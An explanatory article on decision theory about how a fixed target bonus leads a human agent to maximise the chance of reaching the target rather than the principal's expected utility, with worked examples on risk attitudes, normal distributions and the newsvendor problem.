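# Fixed targets and expected utility: what an agent maximises when only reaching the target is rewarded

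## What goes wrong when an agent is paid only for reaching a target?

In delegation under a fixed target, a principal leaves a choice between uncertain options to an agent and rewards the agent only if the result reaches a number set in advance. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from the economics of agency, where *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) defined an agency relationship as one in which one party acts for another in some domain of decisions, and gave employer and employee as an example. Many companies set performance targets for their divisions to decentralise decisions (Abbas, Matheson and Bordley, 2009). A division head who earns a bonus for a profit of ten million, and nothing more for a profit of thirty million, is an agent with a fixed target. Decision theorists study this arrangement because the agent's best choice is often not the best one for the principal.

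Suppose an agent gets a fixed bonus only if profit reaches 10 million. Option A brings in 11 million for certain. Option B brings in 30 million with probability 0.6 and 5 million otherwise, so its average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 million. A always reaches the target and B reaches it 60% of the time, so the agent chooses A, and the principal gives up 9 million on average.

Now suppose the target is 12 and the agent must choose between A and option D, which brings in 12 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The agent takes D because A can never reach the target, even though D brings in only 2.4 on average and A brings in a certain 11.

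| Option | Possible results | Average | Chance of reaching 10 | Chance of reaching 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 for certain | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 30 (probability 0.6) or 5 (0.4) | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 12 (probability 0.2) or 0 (0.8) | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent has the same temperament and follows the same rule in both choices, though it would seem timid to someone who saw it turn down B and reckless to someone who saw it take D. Its behaviour differs because the target lies in a different place among the results that the options can produce. A target of 12 is not harmful in itself, because if B had also been on offer, the agent would have taken it, and B has the highest average of the three.

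### What the principal wants

So far this section has used averages to measure the principal's interests, but a principal may have good reason to prefer a certain 11 to a gamble that averages 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket, but not for a pauper. Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the more ducats they already have.

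Decision theorists handle this by giving every possible result a number, its utility, which measures how much the principal values it. An option is then a list of possible results with a probability for each (the literature often calls it a lottery). The option's expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where the x's are the possible results, the p's their probabilities and u the principal's utility function. Expected utility theory holds that a rational chooser picks the option for which this sum is largest. People often fail to choose that way, as the encyclopedia entry acknowledges, but here the theory serves as a standard: it defines which option the principal would want the agent to take.

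Utilities are awkward to compare directly because they have no natural unit. The certain equivalent expresses the utility of an uncertain option in money, as the sure amount that the principal values exactly as much as the option. Take a principal whose utility is the square root of profit. Option B has an expected utility of 0.6 × √30 + 0.4 × √5, about 4.18, and the sure profit with that utility is 4.18², or about 17.5. This principal would accept no less than a certain 17.5 in exchange for B, although B averages 20. A principal whose certain equivalents are below the averages is risk-averse. A risk-neutral principal considers only the averages, and a risk-seeking one would demand more than the average to give up a gamble.

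The square-root principal still prefers B to A, since 17.5 is more than 11. To find how cautious a principal must be to prefer A, as the agent does, we can set the utility of 5 to 0 and the utility of 30 to 1, because the zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. B's expected utility is then 0.6, so the principal prefers A only if a profit of 11 has a utility above 0.6. The step from 5 to 11 must therefore be worth more than 60% of the step from 5 to 30, although in money it is only 24% of it. For the square-root principal, it is worth about a third. A principal whose utility is −1/x is cautious enough, since 11 then has a utility of about 0.65 on this scale. For principals who prefer A, the target of 10 does no harm in this choice.

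Option D is much harder to defend. If a profit of 0 has utility 0 and a profit of 12 has utility 1, a principal prefers D to A only if a profit of 11 has a utility below 0.2. The last unit of profit would have to be worth more than four times as much as the first eleven together. That could be true for someone who owes 12 tomorrow and loses everything if the payment is short, but for hardly anyone else.

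The loss from a bad choice can also be measured in money. Hupman and Abbas (2014), in *Optimizing Fixed Targets in Organizations Through Simulation*, define the value gap as the certain equivalent of the principal's preferred option minus that of the option the agent picks. The gap is zero when both would pick the same option. For a risk-neutral principal, it is 9 when the agent takes A over B and 8.6 when the agent takes D over A. For the square-root principal, the first gap is smaller, about 6.5, and the second is larger, about 10.5, because D's certain equivalent is only about 0.5.

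### What the agent goes by

A fixed target is a known number T. The agent succeeds if the result is at least T and fails otherwise, so it ranks options by their chance of success, P(X ≥ T), where X is the option's uncertain result. Hupman and Abbas contrast a fixed target with an uncertain one, whose value the agent learns only after choosing, as when a business unit has to match the growth of a stock index.

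This ranking leaves out most of what expected utility takes into account, because it uses only whether a result reaches the target and ignores how far above or below it the result falls. The encyclopedia entry's example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk shows how much this matters. The probability of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. If the three utilities are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the results keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, against 4.4 for leaving it at home, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

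Suppose the walker delegates the decision to an agent who earns a reward if the walker stays dry. The chance of success is 1 with the umbrella and 0.4 without it, whatever the walker's utilities, so the agent always packs the umbrella. That is right for the first walker and wrong for the second. Taking more care wouldn't change the agent's choice, because the walkers differ in the sizes of their utilities, while the reward depends only on whether the outcome's utility reaches the target.

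The principal and agent cannot come into conflict when one option dominates the other, meaning that its success chance is at least as high at every possible target and higher at some. For example, a version of B that paid 30 with probability 0.7, and 5 otherwise, would dominate B. Every principal who prefers more to less wants the dominating option, however averse to risk, and no fixed target can make the agent strictly prefer the dominated one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher success chance at targets above 5 and up to 11, and B has the higher chance at targets above 11 and up to 30. The principal's preference between them therefore depends on the utilities and the agent's depends on the target, so their preferences can conflict.

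An agent paid only for reaching a target might choose a dominated option, but only when it is as likely to reach the target as the better option. With a target of 10, the agent is indifferent between a certain 11 and a certain 1,000, since both succeed. With a target of 12, it is also indifferent between a certain 11 and a certain 0, since both fail. The agent could then toss a coin and pick the worse option, which could lose the principal a great deal without reducing the agent's pay.

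### Where the question comes from

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) introduced into economics the idea of dividing results into good enough and not good enough. Simon was studying people's limited capacity to calculate, and he used a payoff with only two values to simplify the calculation. A person selling a house, for example, might regard any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory. Psychologists called such a dividing line an aspiration level. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to compare the two. He added that if extra money quickly becomes less valuable to the seller, a step from 0 to 1 may be a fair approximation of the seller's true utility.

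The target-driven agent follows a different rule from the chooser in Simon's paper. Simon's chooser looks for an option whose possible results are *all* satisfactory, and does not rank options by their chance of success. With a target of 10, both choose A. With a target of 12, neither A nor D meets Simon's rule, so his chooser would search for further options or lower the aspiration level, which in Simon's account rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. The agent in the example can't do either, because the principal has set the target and pays by it. Its best available choice is therefore D, which has a one in five chance of reaching the target.

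Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 1988, studied the ranking by success chance as a model of choice in its own right. The "utility mass" model describes a chooser who maximises the probability of a result above some fixed critical value, a rule Manski traced back to the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. As in the umbrella example, the ranking depends only on the order of the results, so stretching or squeezing the utility scale leaves it unchanged. Manski found this property theoretically interesting and argued that such a chooser can be perfectly rational. However, Manski judged the sets of options between which the chooser is indifferent "clearly too large to be reasonable", and proposed breaking ties by a second critical value, then a third, and so on. The model has no principal,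 since the critical value is the chooser's own and nobody else's interests are at stake.

Ali Abbas and James Matheson described the delegation problem in *Utility–Probability Duality*, a working paper of November 2003. Both were decision analysts, who use decision theory to advise organisations on particular choices, and they had in mind executives who manage through targets, with tools such as management by objectives and balanced scorecards. They observed that an executive who sets a manager a fixed target is in effect asking the manager to act as if results had only two values, one for reaching the target and one for missing it. The manager will then prefer whatever makes success most likely, which often fails to maximise the executive's expected utility. The published article, *Normative target-based decision making* (2005), offers a remedy in a target called the aspiration equivalent,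 at which an option's chance of success equals its expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the basic problem assumes

In the basic form of the problem, Abbas and Matheson assume that the principal and agent agree on the probabilities or, equivalently, that the principal trusts the agent's estimates. Both parties in the example know that B succeeds six times in ten, so pessimism about B is not why the agent chooses A, and better information would not change the choice.

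The agent also chooses only once, from a fixed set of options, which is a strong restriction. Simon reported that when he tried a problem with a very uncertain payoff on students and friends, they were extremely reluctant to stay within the options it allowed. Faced with an option that would bring either a very large profit or ruin, they tried to invent others that were less exposed to chance. A manager who faces A and D with a target of 12 would presumably also look for other options, or try to gamble again after a first failure.

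Finally, the agent only chooses an option, and no later effort can make a good result more likely. Most of contract theory starts from the opposite case. In the field as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) describes it, pay depends on performance because the interests of employer and employee conflict and the employer cannot fully observe what the employee does. Here the reward itself creates the conflict, because the agent has no reason to favour A or B until the principal announces a target, and on a flat salary could pick B without losing anything. Later sections relax each of these assumptions. Effort in particular gives principals a reason to set targets despite the distortion.

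## Why does the agent maximise a probability, whatever the agent's own attitude to risk?

A cautious manager and a gambler make the same choices under a simple bonus contract, because the contract has only two levels of pay.

Suppose a manager earns base pay w, plus a bonus b if the result reaches the target T. The manager's own utility function for money is v, which has nothing to do with the principal's function u. An option with uncertain result X earns the bonus with probability P(X ≥ T) and base pay alone otherwise, so the manager's expected utility is

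v(w + b) × P(X ≥ T) + v(w) × [1 − P(X ≥ T)]

Collecting the terms that contain the success chance gives

v(w) + [v(w + b) − v(w)] × P(X ≥ T)

The first term and the square bracket are the same whichever option the manager picks, and the bracket is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. Only the success chance depends on the choice, so the manager does best by making it as large as possible.

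Suppose a manager earns base pay of 100,000, plus a bonus of 300,000 for reaching the target of 10 million. A timid manager's utility might be the square root of pay in thousands, which is 10 without the bonus and 20 with it. Option A, the certain 11 million, then has an expected utility of 20. Option B, which brings in 30 million with probability 0.6 and 5 million otherwise, has 10 + 10 × 0.6 = 16, so the timid manager takes A. A bold manager's utility might be the square of pay, also in thousands, which is 10,000 without the bonus and 160,000 with it. A then has an expected utility of 160,000 and B has 10,000 + 150,000 × 0.6 = 100,000, so the bold manager takes A too.

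A person's attitude to risk shows in how they value a middling result compared with a good one and a bad one, but with two levels of pay there is no middling result. The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, so base pay can have utility 0 and base pay plus bonus utility 1 for every manager. Timid and bold managers then have identical utilities. Doubling the bonus doubles what is at stake and may prompt more effort, but for the same reason it doesn't change how the manager ranks the options.

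### How little the result assumes

The derivation used expected utility, but it is enough to make the much weaker assumption that the manager prefers a higher chance of the better of two prizes. The statistician Leonard Savage built this preference into a theory of rational choice in 1954, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. In his theory, a person considers one event more probable than another if they would rather stake a good prize on it. Under one of his axioms, the size of the prize must not affect which event they pick. A manager who chooses between A and B under a bonus contract is staking the bonus on one of two events, "A reaches the target" or "B reaches the target".

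Some departures from expected utility therefore make no difference here. In one version of the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. But the pattern requires three possible prizes, so a manager with these preferences would still take the option most likely to earn the bonus.

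Misweighing probabilities is harmless too, as long as a higher probability always gets a higher weight. If π(p) is the weight that the manager gives to a probability p, the value of an option becomes

v(w) + [v(w + b) − v(w)] × π(P(X ≥ T))

A manager who treats a chance of 0.2 as if it were 0.3, and a chance of 0.6 as if it were 0.5, still ranks 0.6 above 0.2. The result fails if the weight a manager gives to a chance depends on something besides the probability. For example, a manager who marks down the chances of unfamiliar projects might prefer a familiar project with a 0.5 chance of success to an unfamiliar one with a 0.6 chance.

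Experimental economists use the same property to find out what people believe. Under a common method, the quadratic scoring rule, a person states the probability of an event and loses money in proportion to the squared error of the answer. Risk-averse people can gain by shading their answers towards 0.5. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, replace the varying sum with a fixed prize, which the person wins if the squared error is smaller than a random number. A larger error means a smaller chance of the prize, so people do best by answering honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. They prove that this also holds for people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, provided that their beliefs obey the laws of probability. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities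 with Binary Lotteries*, likewise identify weak conditions under which rewarding people with chances of a prize works for some who do not maximise expected utility.

The laboratory evidence on such payments is mixed. In Hossain and Okui's experiment, subjects' answers were closer to the true probability under the fixed prize than under the quadratic rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) found that subjects who were generally risk-averse about money moved significantly towards risk neutrality when paid in chances of a prize. However, Hossain and Okui cite a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which such payments worked much worse than money. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, report that the procedure failed in two standard tests of risk attitude.

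Subjects in these experiments face a harder task than a manager with a bonus contract. When a gamble pays out in lottery tickets, the subject has to combine the odds of the gamble with the odds of the lottery to find the choice most likely to win. A manager with a fixed target needs to know only the chance of reaching it. The failures are therefore weak evidence against the result, though they do suggest that people may choose badly when the chance of success is hard to work out.

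### The utility function that the contract imposes

A manager with a fixed target acts as if results had only two values. If those values are 0 below the target and 1 at or above it, their expected value is the probability of reaching the target. Abbas, Matheson and Bordley (2009), in *Effective utility functions induced by organizational target-based incentives*, introduced the term "effective utility function" for the function a division should use to select projects if it wants the best chance of achieving its targets. For a single fixed target, this function steps from 0 to 1 at the target.

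The table compares the step with the square-root principal's utility function, on a scale from 0 at no profit to 1 at 30 million.

| Profit (millions) | Principal's utility | Effective utility, target 10 | Effective utility, target 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a target of 10 million, a rise from 9 to 11 million earns the manager the full reward but adds only 0.06 to the principal's utility. A further rise to 30 million adds 0.39 to the principal's utility but doesn't change the manager's reward.

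A piece of algebra in Abbas and Matheson puts the two functions on the same footing. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the principal's expected utility can also be written as

EU = ∫ u′(t) × P(X ≥ t) dt

where u′(t) is the slope of the utility function at t. Expected utility is thus an average of the success chances at all possible targets, in which each target counts for as much as utility rises there. Option B brings in at least 5 million for certain, and the first 5 million account for 0.41 of the principal's utility. It reaches every level from there to 30 million with probability 0.6, and those levels account for the other 0.59. Its expected utility is 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.6, or about 0.76, against 0.61 for A. A fixed target replaces this average with the success chance at one point.

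The step becomes a smooth curve when a project is only part of what decides whether the division reaches its target. Suppose the division's other business brings in 20 million on average, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 5 million, and the manager earns the bonus if total profit reaches 30 million. The effective utility of a project's profit is then the chance that the rest of the business makes up the difference:

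| Project's profit (millions) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bonus | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

This curve is S-shaped: it steepens up to 10 million and flattens after that. The manager would turn down a certain 5 million for a coin toss between 0 and 10 million, because the toss raises the chance of the bonus from 16% to 26%. But the manager would prefer a certain 15 million to a coin toss between 10 and 20 million, because the toss lowers the chance from 84% to 74%. The manager therefore seeks risk below 10 million and avoids it above. The manager's own attitude to risk again plays no part, because pay still has only two levels.

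Abbas and colleagues show that many target-based incentives induce S-shaped functions, and discuss the problems these may cause in organisations. An S-shaped function isn't always worse for the principal than a step. In the example, A now gives the manager a 58% chance of the bonus and B a 66% chance, so the manager chooses B, as a principal with square-root utility would want. If the standard deviation of the other profits were only 1 million, the curve would be almost a step, and the manager would go back to A because it would give an 84% chance of the bonus, compared with 60% for B.

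### Pay that rises above the target

Many contracts pay more for a result well above the target than for one that just reaches it. Suppose the manager with the target of 10 million earns, on top of the bonus, 15,000 for each million of profit beyond it. A then pays 415,000 for certain. B pays 700,000 with probability 0.6 and 100,000 otherwise, which averages 460,000. A risk-neutral manager takes B, while the manager with square-root utility still takes A. The manager's attitude to risk matters again because there are now three possible levels of pay: 100,000, 415,000 and 700,000. The risk-neutral manager prefers B once the extra pay exceeds about 10,900 per million, and the square-root manager only once it exceeds about 17,500. To predict the choice, the principal now has to know the manager's attitude to risk as well as the chances of reaching the target.

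A cap on pay has the opposite effect. If the extra pay stops at a profit of 12 million, B pays at most 430,000 and averages 298,000, so even the risk-neutral manager goes back to A. The same happens with any cap below 25 million. Above the cap, the manager is indifferent to further profit, as under a plain bonus contract. If a pay plan is flat up to a threshold, rises from there to a cap and is flat beyond it, a risk-neutral manager's effective utility function has the same shape.

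### An agent who cares about the result itself

The derivation also assumes that the result affects the manager only through the bonus. A manager who owns shares in the company gains from every extra million of profit. If the shares are worth 10,000 more for each extra million, a risk-neutral manager still takes A, but if they are worth 15,000 more, the manager takes B. Even a tiny stake breaks ties that the bonus alone would leave, such as the one between a certain 11 million and a certain 1,000 million.

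Other personal stakes conflict with the principal's interests. A manager who would lose their job after a profit of 5 million has more reason than before to avoid B. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their own scheme fails if the agent has a personal stake that the person setting the payments can't observe. They cite a proof by Karni and Safra (1995) that no scoring rule can then elicit the probability of an event without complete knowledge of the agent's utility function.

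### Several targets

A principal can split the bonus between two targets for the same result. If the manager earns 150,000 for reaching 10 million and another 150,000 for reaching 20 million, A pays 250,000 for certain, while B pays 400,000 with probability 0.6 and 100,000 otherwise. The risk-neutral manager and the square-root manager both choose B, but a more cautious manager, with utility −1/pay, chooses A.

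Targets may also concern different results, such as profit and safety. With separate bonuses b₁ and b₂, a risk-neutral manager's expected pay is

w + b₁ × P(X₁ ≥ T₁) + b₂ × P(X₂ ≥ T₂)

so the success chances add up, each in proportion to its bonus. If the manager earns a single joint bonus b for meeting both targets, there are again two levels of pay, and every manager maximises P(X₁ ≥ T₁ and X₂ ≥ T₂). Consider three options:

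| Option | Chance of meeting the profit target | Chance of meeting the safety target | Chance of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

E meets both targets or neither, and F always meets exactly one. With two equal bonuses, a risk-neutral manager prefers G and is indifferent between E and F. A cautious manager prefers F to E because F guarantees one bonus, while a bold manager prefers E to F. All three managers choose E under a joint bonus.

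Which of these contracts is better depends on how the principal values the two results in combination. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* studies this question for utility in general. It confirms that for a single result, such as money, any bounded utility function that never falls can be expressed as a probability of meeting a target, but that this is not always possible for several results. A joint bonus suits a principal for whom profit without safety is worthless. A principal who needs only one of the two, either profit or safety, would most want F, which every manager with a joint bonus ranks last.

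## Which choices does a fixed target favour, and what does that cost?

Because the agent ignores how far a result lands above or below the target, it can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the target is 80 and the agent can choose among three projects:

| Project | Possible results | Average | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 500 (probability 0.90) or 75 (0.10) | 457.5 | 0.90 |
| J | 85 (0.91) or 75 (0.09) | 84.1 | 0.91 |
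| K | 85 (0.92) or a loss of 1,000 (0.08) | −1.8 | 0.92 |

The agent ranks K first, J second and H last, which is the reverse of their order by average. It prefers J to H because the extra 415 in a good year adds nothing to the bonus. It prefers K to J because a loss of 1,000 is no worse for the agent than a result of 75. In *The Impact of a Target on Newsvendor Decisions*, Chen, Long and Perakis reject the success chance as a guide to decisions because it ignores the size of a possible loss, which they consider critical to people who choose under risk.

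The agent turns down risks worth taking because it ignores any excess over the target, and it accepts risks not worth taking because it ignores the size of a shortfall.

### The rule for normally distributed results

The effect of the target is easiest to see when results follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that is fully described by its mean m and its standard deviation s. The chance of reaching a target T is then

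P(X ≥ T) = Φ((m − T)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ rises with z, so the agent does best by choosing the option with the highest value of

(m − T)/s

This ratio is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the target. An option with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 is one standard deviation above a target of 80 and reaches it 84% of the time.

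Investors have a similar rule. *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* credits Roy (1952) with the idea of choosing investments by the chance that the return falls short of a goal. Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If the mean is above the target, the inequality implies that the chance of a shortfall is at most s²/(m − T)². This limit is lowest where (m − T)/s is highest, so the ratio is a reasonable guide even for someone who knows only the mean and standard deviation. But the limit is loose. At a ratio of 2 it is 25%, whereas the chance of a shortfall under a normal distribution is 2.3%.

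Now suppose that a division can take on as much risk as it likes, and that the best mean it can get at standard deviation s is

m = 70 + 2s − s²/40

The division brings in 70 if it takes no risk. As the standard deviation s increases, the mean rises to 110 at s = 40 and then falls. The principal is risk-averse and values an option at its mean minus 0.025s². This is the certain equivalent that Hupman and Abbas use for normal results and an exponential utility function, here with a risk aversion of 0.05. Along the curve, the certain equivalent is 70 + 2s − s²/20, which is highest at s = 20. The principal therefore prefers the option with a mean of 100, which is worth the same to the principal as a certain 90.

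The agent maximises (m − T)/s, which along the curve equals

2 − s/40 − (T − 70)/s

If the target is 70 or less, the agent takes the certain 70 and cannot fail. Above 70, the best choice is s = √(40(T − 70)), which gives these results:

| Target | Standard deviation the agent chooses | Mean | Chance of success | Worth to the principal | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 70 | 100% | 70 | 20 |
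| 80 | 20 | 100 | 84% | 90 | 0 |
| 100 | 34.6 | 109.3 | 61% | 79.3 | 10.7 |
| 160 | 60 | 100 | 16% | 10 | 80 |

With a target of 60, the principal's preferred option would succeed 97.7% of the time. The agent accepts a mean 30 lower to remove the 2.3% chance of missing the target, although the principal would accept a drop of only 10 to be free of the risk. With a target of 100, the preferred option would succeed half the time, and the agent raises this to 61% by taking more risk. The mean rises by 9.3, but the principal would need a rise of 20 to make up for the added risk.

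A target of 160 is far above any mean the division can achieve, so the agent needs a wide spread of results to have a real chance of reaching it. The agent's choice has the same mean as under a target of 80, but three times the standard deviation. The principal loses nothing under the target of 80, for reasons the next section explains.

The value gap in this example is (s − 20)²/20, so small mistakes lose little value. A target of 75 loses 1.7 and a target of 90 loses 3.4. But a target of 70 loses 20, as much as a target of 110, because at 70 the agent can stop taking risks altogether. The loss also depends on the principal. A risk-neutral principal would want the mean of 110 and would lose 40, 10, 0.7 and 10 under the four targets in the table, so for that principal 80 is too low and 100 is nearly right.

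Hupman and Abbas describe the agent's behaviour as a price for risk. An agent who holds an option with mean m and standard deviation s will accept one more unit of variance (the square of the standard deviation) in return for an increase in the mean of

(m − T)/(2s²)

To accept slightly more variance, the principal always needs the mean to rise by 0.025 per unit of added variance. For the option with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the agent needs a rise of 0.05 per unit if the target is 60, twice what the principal needs, and 0.025 if the target is 80. With a target of 100, the agent would accept slightly more variance with no rise in the mean. With a target of 160, the agent would even accept a fall in the mean of 0.075 per unit of added variance.

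### Why a higher target means more risk

The agent in the example takes more risk whenever the target goes up. DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001) prove in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* that this holds for any set of normally distributed options. Their paper is about people who adjust their own targets from experience, but the proof also applies to a target set by someone else.

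Let T₁ be the higher target and T₂ the lower one. Suppose that the agent picks option 1, with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, when the target is T₁, and option 2, with m₂ and s₂, when it is T₂. Each option must be at least as good as the other at the target for which the agent picks it:

(m₁ − T₁)/s₁ ≥ (m₂ − T₁)/s₂

(m₂ − T₂)/s₂ ≥ (m₁ − T₂)/s₁

When the two inequalities are added, the terms with m₁ and m₂ cancel. What remains is

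(T₁ − T₂)/s₁ ≤ (T₁ − T₂)/s₂

Since T₁ − T₂ is positive, s₁ must be at least as large as s₂. The means cancel, so the proof doesn't show whether the extra risk brings a higher mean. In the example, the extra risk raises the mean for targets up to 110, but above that the agent takes more risk for a lower mean.

The result can fail for other distributions. Suppose one project brings in 5 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 otherwise, while another brings in 12 or 4 with equal probability. With a target of 5, the agent chooses the project that might lose 1,000. With a target of 10, that project can never reach it, so the agent switches to the other, which is far less risky. A principal who worries about rare, large losses therefore can't rely on a low target to prevent them.

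### Options that no target selects

DellaVigna and LiCalzi also show which options an agent might choose by plotting each option as a point, with its standard deviation s on the horizontal axis and its mean m on the vertical axis. The target is a point on the vertical axis at height T. The ratio (m − T)/s is the slope of the line from the target to the option, so the agent chooses the option with the steepest line. Raising the target moves the start of the lines upwards, and the steepest line then leads to an option with a higher standard deviation.

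Whatever the target, the agent can choose only options on the upper part of a string stretched tightly around all the points. In DellaVigna and LiCalzi's chart, this rules out an option with a higher mean than most of the others.

The principal's favourite can be among the options that this rules out. Suppose there are only three:

| Standard deviation | Mean | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|
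| 10 | 80 | 77.5 |
| 20 | 89 | 79 |
| 30 | 100 | 77.5 |

The principal prefers the middle option, but the agent never chooses it, because it lies just below the straight line between the other two, which passes through a mean of 90 at a standard deviation of 20. With a target below 70 the agent chooses the option with a mean of 80, and with a target above 70 it chooses the one with a mean of 100. At exactly 70 it is indifferent between those two and considers the middle option worse than either. The principal therefore loses 1.5 compared with the middle option, whatever the target. On the smooth curve of the earlier example, no option is ruled out for every target in this way, because the curve bends downwards throughout and every point on it is the best choice for some target.

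### A wider choice can make a bad target more costly

When a target is far too low, giving the agent more projects to choose from can increase the principal's average loss. Hupman and Abbas simulated 10,000 decisions at each of many targets for a risk-neutral organisation, drawing each project's mean and variance at random between 0 and 1. With a target of 0, the average value gap was about 0.05 when the agent had two projects to choose from and over 0.25 when it had twenty. If the scale from 0 to 1 represents $50 million, the average loss per decision rises from about $2.5 million to more than $12.5 million.

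The gap widens because the principal's best option improves faster than the agent's choice. The higher of two random means is 0.67 on average, and the highest of twenty is 0.95. An agent with a low target uses much of the wider choice to find a project with low variance, which doesn't benefit a risk-neutral principal. In another set of simulations, projects with higher means tended to have higher variances, as investments often do. Low targets then hurt the principal even more, and high targets hurt less.

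### A shop that orders perishable stock

The distortion doesn't depend on normal distributions. Operations researchers have studied it in the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much stock to order before knowing demand. Suppose a shop buys a perishable product at 4 a unit and sells it at 10. Unsold stock is worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units.

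Each additional unit earns 6 if it sells and loses 4 if it doesn't, so for a risk-neutral principal it is worth ordering as long as its probability of selling is at least 0.4. That holds up to the 600th unit. The expected profit from ordering q units is 6q − q²/200, which reaches its maximum of 1,800 at q = 600.

The agent running the shop earns a bonus if profit reaches T. An order of q units yields a profit of at most 6q, so the agent must order at least T/6. With a larger order, the shop has to sell more units to cover its cost. Profit is 10 times the number sold minus 4q, so it reaches T only if demand is at least (T + 4q)/10. Each unit ordered beyond T/6 raises the demand needed for the bonus without benefiting the agent, who therefore orders exactly T/6 and earns the bonus if everything sells.

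| Target | Order | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 90% | 550 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 80% | 1,000 |
| 1,800 | 300 | 70% | 1,350 |
| 3,600 | 600 | 40% | 1,800 |
| 5,400 | 900 | 10% | 1,350 |

Lau (1980) observed in *The Newsboy Problem under Alternative Optimization Objectives* that managers commonly try to maximise the chance of reaching a budgeted profit, an aim the literature had largely ignored. The agent's order equals the target divided by the profit per unit, a formula that Shi and Guo (2012), in *Profit Target Setting for Multiple Divisions*, attribute to Kabak and Schiff (1978).

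Demand does not appear in the formula, so an agent with a target of 1,800 would still order 300 if demand could be anything up to 2,000. That order would have an expected profit of 1,575. The best order would double to 1,200 and the highest expected profit would rise to 3,600, so the principal's loss would grow from 450 to 2,025. A principal who delegates the order because the agent knows the local market gets no benefit from that knowledge.

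Khanra (2014) notes in *Multi-product newsboy problem with satiation objective* that Norland and Lau both showed in 1980 that the order doesn't depend on the distribution of demand if running out of stock costs nothing. Suppose instead that the shop loses 1 in goodwill for every unit of demand it can't meet. An order of 300 would then earn a profit of 1,800 only if demand were exactly 300, so the agent orders more. With demand of up to 1,000 it orders 400 and succeeds 66% of the time, and with demand of up to 2,000 it orders about 543. Its order now depends on the distribution of demand, but is still much smaller than the principal would like.

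### Why the best expected profit is the wrong target

A principal who knows that the shop can earn 1,800 on average might well choose 1,800 as the target. The agent then orders 300 when it should order 600. An order of 300 reaches the target 70% of the time, whereas an order of 600 reaches it only if demand is at least 420, which happens 58% of the time.

The same approach would work if the results were symmetric. DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that when every option's results are spread evenly around its mean, a target equal to the highest available mean makes the agent choose the option with that mean, because it succeeds half the time and all the others succeed less often. In the division's example, a target of 110 leads the agent to the option with a mean of 110. The shop's profit is not symmetric, because each unit ordered can earn at most 6 but can lose 4. The agent has the best chance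 of reaching the target T by ordering T/6, the smallest order that can earn that much.

Chen and colleagues show that a target of 1,800 would also work for an agent who cared about the size of a shortfall. Their measure is how many of an order's worst results can be included in an average that still reaches the target. For the order of 600, the average over all results is 1,800. For the order of 300, the average reaches 1,800 only without the worst 30% of results. An agent who follows this measure would therefore order 600. It would order too little with a target below 1,800 and too much with a target above it, while an agent with a simple bonus orders too little with any target below 3,600. The result helps to locate the fault in the simple bonus but doesn't remove it, because that bonus gives the agent no reason to use such a measure.

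A target of 3,600 leads to the right order, but a manager may find it unreasonable because the agent will miss it 60% of the time. The agent earns the bonus exactly when the last unit sells, and the last unit of the right order sells with a probability equal to cost divided by price, here 4/10. If the product cost 9 instead of 4, the agent would reach the right target 90% of the time.

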